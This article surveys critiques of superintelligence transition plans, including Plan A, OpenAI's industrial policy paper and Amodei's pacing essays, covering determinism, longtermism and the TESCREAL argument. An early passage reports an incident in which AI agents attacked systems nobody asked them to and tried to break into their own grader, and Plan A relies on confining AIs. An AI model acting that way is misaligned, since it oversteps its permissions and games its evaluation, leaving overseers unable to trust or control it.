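# Critiques of superintelligence transition plans from AI ethics, labor and postcolonial scholars

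## What are the transition plans, and who criticizes them?

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. No such system exists, but several companies are trying to build one. Since 2025, researchers, campaigners and the companies themselves have published transition plans, which are proposals for how governments, companies or society should get from today's AI to superintelligence, or hold it off, without disaster. AI-ethics scholars, labor advocates and writers on colonialism object that such thinking leaves out the people and harms they study.

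Definitions of superintelligence differ only slightly. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines it as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, use similar wording but add that superintelligence is hypothetical and that nobody should treat it as inevitable. They also define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with general cognitive abilities that need not exceed human ones. Critics tend to write "AGI" where planners write "superintelligence", but they are mostly arguing about the same prospect.

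Two technical worries, alignment and loss of control, recur in the plans. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or society intend. Because developers train modern AI instead of writing out its behavior line by line, a system can learn to score well without learning what the score was supposed to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a recent case he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. That would be close to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. The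 most severe concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

### The four plans

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (March 2025) is the oldest of the main plans discussed here. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, wrote it with Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought. An intelligence explosion is a burst of progress in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Müller and Spielkamp quote the paper's figure that the effective cognitive labor of AI models grows more than twentyfold a year, so business as usual could continue only if several trends in training and computing stopped at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of technological change in a few years. They list "grand challenges" that would result, among them AI-enabled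 autocracy, new weapons, the treatment of digital beings and a scramble for resources in space. They propose preparing now, because some of the challenges will arrive before superintelligent AI can help and some remedies take years to set up. They concede the appeal of the alternative, which is to align superintelligent AI first and leave it to solve everything else.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is mostly about the economy. The company's global affairs team wrote the 13-page paper and released it on April 6, 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a "New Deal"*, Fortune). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) highlights its proposals for a public wealth fund, safety-net programs that respond quickly to upheaval, and faster building of the electricity grid. The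 Decoder also lists higher capital gains taxes on top earners and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The paper includes safety measures too, such as auditing and incident reporting. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine or challenge them. By June it had received more than 400 responses.

The most detailed plan by far is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the small nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but its six authors offer it as a recommendation. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes the authors' call for a "verified slowdown" under an international deal among the major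 powers.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to survive attempts to cheat. The two states take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones (inspectors could find an estimated 98.5 percent) and move them all into data centers that both sides audit. Companies keep training AI there, under a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the most gifted humans. Those systems work on the alignment problem inside guarded buildings, where safety depends much more on confinement than on the AIs' good intentions. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, the AIs get the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons,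 while human governments keep control of ordinary policy. A citizen's dividend, paid regularly to every citizen from the income AI produces, supports people who have lost their jobs, and other countries join on lesser terms in return for a share of the benefits.

Alexander argues that a longer delay would be risky because treaties decay and because the missing 1.5 percent of chips could give a cheating state a decisive lead after somewhat more than a decade. The length of the delay is thus a compromise between the dangers of moving too soon and waiting too long, which is relevant when a critic describes the planners as people in a hurry.

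Amodei sets out his plan in two essays. The September essay proposes three steps: each leading AI company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access an employee has; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that let government block dangerous training or releases. He would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Federal law should set minimum requirements that states can add to, and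 companies that comply should still be open to lawsuits, according to passages reproduced in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

The planners disagree about how much to slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for negotiating with China. Using its own model, the group forecasts that Amodei's waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty. Although this is a forecast rather than an observation, it shows how far apart the two proposals are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further,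 proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances altogether, cap the scale of AI training and track chips to enforce the cap. An objection to OpenAI's wealth fund may well not apply to any of these proposals.

### The critics

AI ethics, as its practitioners usually use the term, studies what AI already does to people, such as through discrimination or surveillance, and who holds power over it. Alignment research is a separate tradition with different founders and mostly different funders. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) examines racism in search results, and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) examines how apparently neutral systems reproduce racial hierarchy. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, and has written with the philosopher Émile Torres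 against the project of building AGI.

Labor researchers and advocates ask who does the work behind AI and how AI affects other workers. In *Ghost Work* (2019), Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri described the hidden workforce that keeps online services running. The sociologist Milagros Miceli studies data work, the paid labeling, rating and moderating of material used to train and check AI systems. So does Mark Graham, who wrote *Feeding the Machine* (2024) with James Muldoon and Callum Cant. Trade unions are also part of this group, although their first concern is usually members whose jobs AI may change or remove.

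Postcolonial critics place AI in the history of empire. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias coined the term "data colonialism" for the taking of data from human life, which they see as a new stage of colonial appropriation. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, describes Western companies' algorithms in Africa in similar terms. Much of this writing concerns the Global South, the poorer and formerly colonized countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The groups of critics overlap. Miceli has worked at Gebru's institute, and data work in Nairobi raises both labor and colonial questions.

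These critics hold different positions. DAIR's researchers defend the right of communities to refuse a harmful system outright, even one that works. AlgorithmWatch builds tools for assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights, which assumes that some systems will pass. Müller and Spielkamp also say they take long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, whereas Gebru and Torres want developers to give up on AGI and build tools for well-defined tasks. Unions bargain over the terms on which AI enters a workplace, which stops short of refusing it.

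In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare critical AI scholars with the existential-risk camp and with accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. They say the critical scholars favor regulation and influenced the European Union's AI Act. But they also accuse these scholars of fatalism, of believing that AI's harms run so deep that governing it is futile, and they cite Benjamin and Noble as evidence. The two descriptions can hardly fit the same people. The charge of fatalism seems doubtful, at least for Noble, who ends her book by calling for public alternatives to commercial search engines.

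Very little of this criticism addresses a particular plan. This is partly because the books by Noble, Benjamin, Gray and Suri, and Graham and colleagues all came out before any of the four plans existed. But newer work also criticizes movements and general attitudes. Oldenburg and Papyshev, for example, compare a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR's research philosophy. All three documents state general views, and a government could not carry out any of them.

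Müller and Spielkamp are the clearest exception, since they name "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" and quote it three times. But they use it as one of several examples, alongside blog posts by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their case is against AGI talk and against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. Karpf (2026) replied directly to Amodei's September essay within days, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, shares the critics' suspicion of corporate power but doesn't quite belong to any of the three groups. The Toda Peace Institute had earlier objected to Amodei's idea of a coalition of democracies, arguing that risks of the size he describes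 call for governance that reaches beyond one bloc. The four people Goldman quotes on OpenAI's document are AI policy specialists from institutions such as the Inter-American Development Bank and the Carnegie Endowment.

As of early December 2026, five months after Plan A's release, no AI-ethics scholar, labor advocate or writer on data colonialism appears to have published a response to it. The published objections come largely from readers who accept its premises. One of them, commenting under AI Futures Project's announcement, asked why a frightened American government would not take over the AI companies. The three groups' objections to Plan A can only be inferred from what they have written about AGI or the AI industry in general. These inferred objections deserve less weight than an objection from someone who has read the plan, because a critic who read it might drop them or find more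 serious ones.

### How to check a criticism

Much of the criticism is general, so how to test it against a plan depends on the kind of claim it makes. Claims about a plan's contents can be settled by reading the plan. For example, Karpf writes that Amodei "believes we ought to trust the AI industry to effectively regulate itself". But in the September essay, Amodei calls on governments to require other leading companies to accept embedded evaluators, and says that some forms of coordination will need government support. The November essay is largely a list of things the law should compel. As a description of the plan, Karpf's sentence is a misreading.

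Karpf's better argument concerns effects. He predicts that evaluators who have desks at Anthropic and earn a fraction of its salaries will end up applying for jobs there, turning independent monitoring into a revolving door. Testing that prediction requires data on where evaluators go next, who pays them, and how bank examiners and company auditors have behaved in similar positions, rather than a closer reading of Amodei. Most effects of a superintelligence plan have not happened yet, so the evidence has to come from precedents like these or from models like Lifland's, and verdicts on effects will often be tentative.

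Other claims concern what should come first. Müller and Spielkamp argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of someone's basic rights. A planner could accept every fact they cite and still give more weight to a small chance of extinction. Only argument helps with this kind of disagreement, because it can expose an inconsistency or a consequence that one side would not accept. Even then, two reasonable people may well be left with different values without either having misread anything.

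A critic who is right about what a plan contains may have found a gap, meaning something the plan's stated aims require but that it omits or provides no mechanism for. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, made this kind of criticism when she told Goldman that OpenAI's ideas "are not wrong" and that the problem is the distance between naming solutions and building ways to achieve them. OpenAI says it wants advanced AI to benefit everyone, so the missing mechanisms count against the document by its own standard, though less than they would if the company had presented the ideas as finished.

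Müller and Spielkamp complain that MacAskill and Moorhouse never mention the environmental damage from AI's energy use. Assuming that is accurate, the omission is a gap only if preparing for an intelligence explosion, as MacAskill and Moorhouse understand the task, requires dealing with that damage. Otherwise the dispute is about priorities, because the complaint is that they should have set themselves a different task.

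## Do the plans treat superintelligence as inevitable?

Several critics accuse the planners of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and people can only adapt to it. They say that anyone who plans for the arrival of superintelligence has already assumed it will arrive, and so skips the most important decision, which is whether to build it.

Müller and Spielkamp describe the mistake as a series of steps. Someone suggests that AGI will possibly or probably exist one day. In later discussion, people drop the probability and treat AGI as a given. Policymakers then fit their other choices around it, although they could also choose to promote or avoid AGI itself. The public ends up debating how to align superintelligence "given that it is coming", and hardly anyone asks which AI systems people want or who should develop them. Someone could accept this argument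 and still think superintelligence is possible, or even likely.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that predictions of superintelligence can be self-fulfilling. Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies where the money is, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their national champions. Other kinds of AI research lose funds and people. All this makes the forecast more likely to come true, whether or not it was sound to begin with. O'Sullivan also argues that people who call alignment the central problem have already assumed that superhuman AI will exist and that the trouble with it is technical. When technology executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us".

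The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", which its promoters can use to justify almost any harm or expense. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate damage from data centers, arguing that people will never coordinate well enough to solve climate change, so AGI offers the best chance. Promoters of earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fixes would work. The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed by its own standards after the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear of Japan.

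The institute goes further and says that people who warn of existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. It cites only a magazine interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which is weak evidence. O'Sullivan gives a better example, OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that AI benefits humanity and is now racing to build the systems its chief executive warns about.

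The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human control. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar lag with AI, long enough for societies to shape it through ordinary regulation and more resilient institutions. They see no need to treat AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

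This criticism mixes two independent claims, that superintelligence is not coming soon and that building it is a choice. Many countries could build nuclear weapons and have chosen not to, so something can be feasible and still optional. O'Sullivan's argument about resources even weakens the first claim, because a prophecy that attracts enough money and talent may well come true.

### Is superintelligence still far off?

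Some of the doubts that critics published in 2025 rested on weak evidence. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Sixty years later, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), who teaches at the University of Tunis, set out to test the idea against the record and counted "exactly zero instances".

El Louadi's main chart shows loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025 with no acceleration. This was weak evidence even at the time, because El Louadi predicted the losses from the growth in computing power, using a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to past models, rather than plotting measured losses. A line drawn this way could not have shown a break in the trend.

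El Louadi also points out that human researchers, not models, conceived every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025. But an AI system can speed up AI research without inventing an architecture. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini models to write and test programs, had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting the training time by 1 percent.

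A second chart in El Louadi's paper compares research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Spending rises from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gains fall from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, and the best models were already getting close, so the gains had to shrink whether or not progress continued.

The testing organization METR measures progress on the kind of work that could feed an intelligence explosion. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had been doubling about every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extended that trend and guessed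 that models might manage month-long tasks in three to six years. At the pace they assumed, going from an hour to a full working month would take a little over four years. This is only an extrapolation, and a model that succeeds half the time at tasks with clear answers is still some way from doing a researcher's job.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute endorsed the view that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only remix what people have made. Results in mathematics made that view hard to defend even then. AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Someone could still call these results recombinations of known ideas, but the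 same description would fit most human mathematics.

Other doubts have held up better. Nobody has reported an intelligence explosion in Good's full sense, in which a machine keeps redesigning itself without human help. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves caution that even hard tests of AI research consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas researchers must choose between directions, work with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. The AI Now Institute cited a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Nothing has refuted their view, since AGI has not arrived and companies have kept adding new methods, but the survey predates most of the progress described here.

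Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption depends less on what models can do, because a hospital that buys a very capable model still has to reorganize its work around it and satisfy regulators. Fast progress in the laboratory therefore does not refute it. The argument is weakest where AI companies use models to automate their own research, because the developer is also the customer and no one outside the company has to adopt anything before the next model improves.

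O'Sullivan objects that forecasters have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. He adds that a window of five to 20 years is convenient because it is near enough to attract investment but too distant for anyone to be held to account. That criticism fits some forecasts better than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize for the podcast of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. He argues that critics have often named a barrier that deep learning would not get past, and that it got past each one within a couple of years. His date may well be too early, but readers will soon be able to check it. Critics who want governments to set superintelligence aside can no longer rely on its being remote,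 and need to argue that building it is a choice.

### Who leaves room for not building it?

Müller and Spielkamp rely mainly on the passage in which MacAskill and Moorhouse write that current trends "must effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. This claim is conditional and leaves open whether the trends will halt.

MacAskill and Moorhouse word their conclusion strongly because their estimates leave a wide margin. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in total research effort over that decade. In their conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers only once training runs have stopped growing, and it never sets off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year in that scenario, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, so even a marked slowdown would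 not change the conclusion. But they do not treat the outcome as inevitable. They give the self-sustaining cycle only about an even chance, and they expect a century of progress in a decade on a path where people keep scaling AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down".

Müller and Spielkamp misread the paper in two other places. They present its "tempting plan", to align superintelligent AI and let it solve everything else, as an example of the optimists' outlook. They then quote its warning that some challenges will come too early for superintelligence to help, and treat it as a fear of unaligned AI. The paper gives this warning in reply to the tempting plan, because even an aligned superintelligence would arrive too late to meet those challenges. They also write that MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out ecological risks. The paper does warn of environmental destruction from explosive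 industrial growth, and of waste heat that could warm the Earth by tens of degrees, though these are future dangers rather than effects of today's data centers.

The charge is still partly right, because MacAskill and Moorhouse plan as if superintelligence were inevitable, though they don't claim that it is. Their introduction lists six kinds of preparation, including spreading data centers across democratic countries, building AI tools for collective decisions and starting early on the rights of digital beings. Another is removing bureaucracy that would hinder governments from using superintelligent AI. None is an attempt to prevent or delay the intelligence explosion, even though by their own calculations only something close to a halt would keep life as it is.

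The charge fits OpenAI's industrial policy paper best. OpenAI writes "as we move toward superintelligence", which treats the move as settled and leaves only its management to discuss. The paper's proposals for wealth funds and shorter working weeks are about sharing the results, while its proposal to build the electricity grid faster would help produce them. Because OpenAI is a developer, the paper's language is also partly a statement of intent. Müller and Spielkamp quote Sam Altman as "confident we know how to build AGI" and count this as determinism. It sounds more like a company announcing its plans, which a government could forbid, than a claim that AGI is inevitable.

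Amodei is harder to place. He would let governments block dangerous training, so under his proposals no particular model is bound to appear. But he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". "Undesirable" is openly a value judgment, while "infeasible" is a prediction about politics. O'Sullivan distrusts such predictions because a pause becomes less feasible each time an influential person declares it infeasible. But O'Sullivan also wrote in 2025 that the logic of the race "forecloses any possibility of genuine pause or democratic deliberation". A year later the head of one of the leading companies was asking for laws to slow the race down, which suggests that this logic rules out less than O'Sullivan thought.

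Accounts of Plan A differ on whether superintelligence is inevitable. Axios paraphrased the authors as saying that people "can't stave off" superintelligence and can only slow it, but the authors' own remarks are less fatalistic. The scenario briefly sketches other courses, including a global moratorium called Plan S. In the discussion after publication, apparently one of the authors at the AI Futures Project called Plan S "a serious proposal" that "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that the pause in Plan A can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

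The authors prefer Plan A because they doubt that a moratorium would last. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a further reason besides decaying treaties and hidden chips, which is that chips and algorithms keep improving. A dangerous system that takes a city-sized data center today might one day run on a university's hardware, and then no government could be sure that others were keeping their word. Stopping that improvement might take authoritarian measures. Alexander also points out that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain a danger while the world waits for the AI that might prevent them. He concludes that the delay should last decades, not centuries.

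A commenter in the same discussion asked why countries with enough political will for Plan A would not simply dismantle the chip supply chain. If they destroyed the factories and the machines that print the chips, a collapse of the deal would matter much less, because rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years. The author replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure", but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage in a world that had stopped developing AI. It would gain little under Plan A, where everyone else also has advanced AI. The commenter answered that chips wear out after about five years, and that countries that had blown up their own machines would probably bomb any country that cheated. They argued about espionage, hardware and how long treaties last, and both assumed that states could decide not to build superintelligence.

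The charge is false of other documents, which propose halting or prohibiting the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that governments halt all work that advances the frontier of general AI, possibly for decades. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announces a Future of Life Institute appeal to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support. Müller and Spielkamp overlook such proposals, and even cite an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky as determinism in "a more pessimist tone". The article's title demands that the world shut down AI development, which would make little sense if Yudkowsky believed nobody could stop it.

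### Does preparing narrow the choice?

The planners generally reply that preparing for an event does not mean welcoming it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give only a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like Plan A will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. He calls that "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change comes in a crisis and favors whoever has a workable plan ready. He would like voters to use Plan A as a minimum standard and ask any politician with an idea about AI whether that idea leads somewhere better.

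Critics can answer that nobody manufactures floods, whereas people are building superintelligence, and some preparations for it, such as a larger electricity grid, may help them build it. Planning also uses up attention. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* puts the Plan A scenario at 90 pages, and one of the scenario's authors admits that Plan S and the other alternatives got much less detail and end ambiguously. A minister who wanted to carry out a moratorium would find far more to work with in the plan for building superintelligence slowly than in the alternatives. This criticism is milder and fairer than the charge of determinism, and it can hold even if every sentence in a plan is true.

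It is less clear how much the planners' attention matters. Müller and Spielkamp argue that expecting superintelligence steers resources, and cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. O'Sullivan mentions that Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, almost forty times as much. If predictions of superintelligence are attracting the money that will make them come true, most of that money comes from people hoping for a profit, who would be unlikely to stop if philosophers and nonprofits gave up writing plans. Some of the planning would also make it easier to refuse to build superintelligence. A government enforcing a moratorium would need to trace chips and inspect data centers, and these are the most detailed parts of Plan A.

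Plan A is more open to this criticism in its account of what happens after a decade of slow progress. By 2036 or 2037 in the story, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live largely on a dividend funded by AI. Kokotajlo wants the build-up to be reversible, and proposes destroying the new data centers if the deal breaks down, so that nobody can race ahead with the extra computing power. But by then almost everyone's income would depend on AI, so although voters could still refuse to go on to superintelligence, they could hardly return to the economy that existed when they were first asked.

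It is also uncertain whether anyone would ask the public. Kokotajlo and Alexander both describe a technical condition for going further: researchers must have solved alignment. Either government could presumably refuse to raise the ceiling on capabilities for other reasons, but neither man describes a point at which the public decides whether it wants superintelligence, even if it were safe. The Future of Life Institute makes public support a separate condition. Plan A could add the same condition without changing its system of chips, audits and ceilings.

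## Do the plans depend on longtermism?

Several critics say the planners overlook today's poor and exploited because they care far too much about adding up benefits to trillions of people in the far future. If the plans depended on such calculations, anyone who rejected longtermism could also reject the plans.

MacAskill has defended both a moderate and a strong version of longtermism. In the moderate version, the far future is one key moral priority among others, while in the strong version, which he developed with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, it is the most important one. The critics usually have the strong version in mind.

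### What future people add

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $10. Similarly, about 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 1 percent chance that all of them die amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Longtermists also count the people who would then never live. If humanity would otherwise have had 100 trillion more members, the expected loss is about a trillion lives, roughly 12,000 times as many. Philosophers disagree about whether never being born harms anyone, and someone who thinks it doesn't can count only the 82 million expected deaths.

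| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss, counting 100 trillion future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 820 million | 10 trillion |
| 1 percent | 82 million | 1 trillion |
| 0.01 percent | 820,000 | 10 billion |
| One in a billion | 8 | 100,000 |

A 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, more than the roughly 60 million who die of all causes in a year. It would therefore be one of the world's worst problems even if future people didn't count. Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also use a 1 percent chance as their example in AlgorithmWatch's position paper. They argue that once planners multiply it by a nearly infinite number of future people, no present concern can compete. They are right about that calculation, but planners can show that a 1 percent risk is serious without counting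 future people.

The plans do need longtermism to show that the risk comes before everything else. An AI policy that cut the chance of everyone dying from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8.2 million expected lives among people now alive. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so ending it would save as many lives in about 14 years. A government choosing between the two would have to compare their costs and decide how much it trusted each estimate. If the 100 trillion future people are also counted, the AI policy saves 100 billion expected lives, and the benefit of ending malaria is tiny by comparison.

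Counting future people also changes the conclusion when the risk of extinction is tiny. A one-in-a-billion risk means eight expected deaths among people alive today, which no government would reorganize its budget to prevent. But a longtermist who accepts expected-value reasoning and expects 100 trillion future people has to treat the same risk as a loss of 100,000 lives.

### False precision and false neutrality

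Loi and colleagues first object to the source of the probabilities. They write that expected value works best with frequencies observed over many trials, as with coin flips. No such frequencies exist for the arrival of superintelligence, so the probabilities come from expert opinion, and using them in a calculation makes those opinions look like measurements. Loi and colleagues cite one researcher who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and note that such researchers themselves call their estimates subjective and "highly-unstable".

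The theory does not require measured frequencies. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage worked out a version for people who have only their own degrees of belief, and governments have to judge one-off events, such as whether a neighbor will invade, in much the same way. But Savage's version only makes a person's choices consistent with one another and does not make their guesses more accurate.

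The objection is strongest against longtermist calculations, though for a reason that Loi and colleagues do not give. If only living people count, lowering the estimated chance of extinction from 10 percent to 0.01 percent cuts the expected deaths from 820 million to 820,000, so anyone who wants the public to act has to defend their estimate. If the calculation includes 100 trillion future people, even the lower probability gives an expected loss larger than the world's population, so the ranking is the same with either estimate. Strong longtermism thus makes the least reliable number in the calculation almost irrelevant, which should make people suspicious of the calculation.

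The objection fails against MacAskill and Moorhouse. Loi and colleagues say that "empirical-sounding estimations of AI risk" now appear in philosophers' writings, and cite two passages from "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" as examples. In one, AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year if current trends continue, and in the other it has grown a hundred-billion-fold. These forecasts may be wrong, but they are extrapolations from trends in computing power and efficiency, and neither is a probability of disaster.

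Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists favor dangers that are easy to model, though they admit that showing this would take empirical research. They describe a slower route to collapse, in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries become less able to cooperate, and a later threat finds them helpless. They consider this about as plausible as collapse from misaligned AI and think it gets much less attention. MacAskill and Moorhouse do list AI-enabled autocracy among their challenges, and Plan A warns of global dictatorship. But these dangers come from someone suddenly gaining power over AI, and the plans give less space to the gradual harm that everyday rights violations could do to democracy.

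The second objection is that the arithmetic isn't politically neutral, although a plan to prevent extinction can seem so because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad. A sum can easily include a trillion lives, but dignity and justice are hard to count, so they get left out. Loi and colleagues prefer to treat basic rights as what the philosopher Robert Nozick called side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person, however large the benefit to others.

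This objection does not depend on future people. The figure of 82 million expected deaths also counts nothing but deaths, so a planner who gave up longtermism would still have to answer the objection. But a side-constraint forbids particular acts, such as locking up innocent people to prevent a disaster. It does not determine which danger a government should work on first, and tracing computer chips or delaying a training run hardly violates anybody's basic rights. Rights may even strengthen the planners' case, because a defender of rights should object when companies impose a serious risk of death on eight billion people without asking them, whatever the expected value.

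Loi and colleagues agree that future people matter and that the present generation should take steps to leave them a decent world. They reject the mathematics that longtermists base on that claim, but would accept forecasting and systematic comparison of risks within limits set by justice and autonomy.

### The TESCREAL argument

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the planners' way of thinking back to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds, and the Extropians of the early 1990s were their first organized movement. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion. Cosmists want humanity's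 descendants to spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists extend that effort to the far future.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres says they coined the word to save space, because they kept having to explain that some influential person belonged to several of these movements at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, had ties to all seven.

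In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) describes the evidence as the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and connections, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. From the nineteenth century, followers of Francis Galton tried to change populations over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the 1990s, proponents of a second wave hoped that genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the term in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to a guide to the paper by Globaia.

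Gebru and Torres argue that old prejudices were passed down through the same intellectual tradition. They point to a preoccupation with IQ and to approving citations of Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence many scholars regard as racist. They also see a religious pattern in the belief that AGI will bring either paradise or the end of the world, and that the same small group must secure paradise and prevent catastrophe. Longtermists put numbers on these stakes. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the reachable universe, which makes the 1.3 billion now living in severe poverty negligible by comparison. Gebru adds that this view suits billionaires, because they can live up to it by trying to save humanity, without having to share their wealth or treat their workers better.

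The paper also argues on engineering grounds that AGI cannot be shown to be safe, because engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. The strength of this argument doesn't depend on any link between transhumanism and eugenics, and the argument matters for any plan that relies on outside evaluators.

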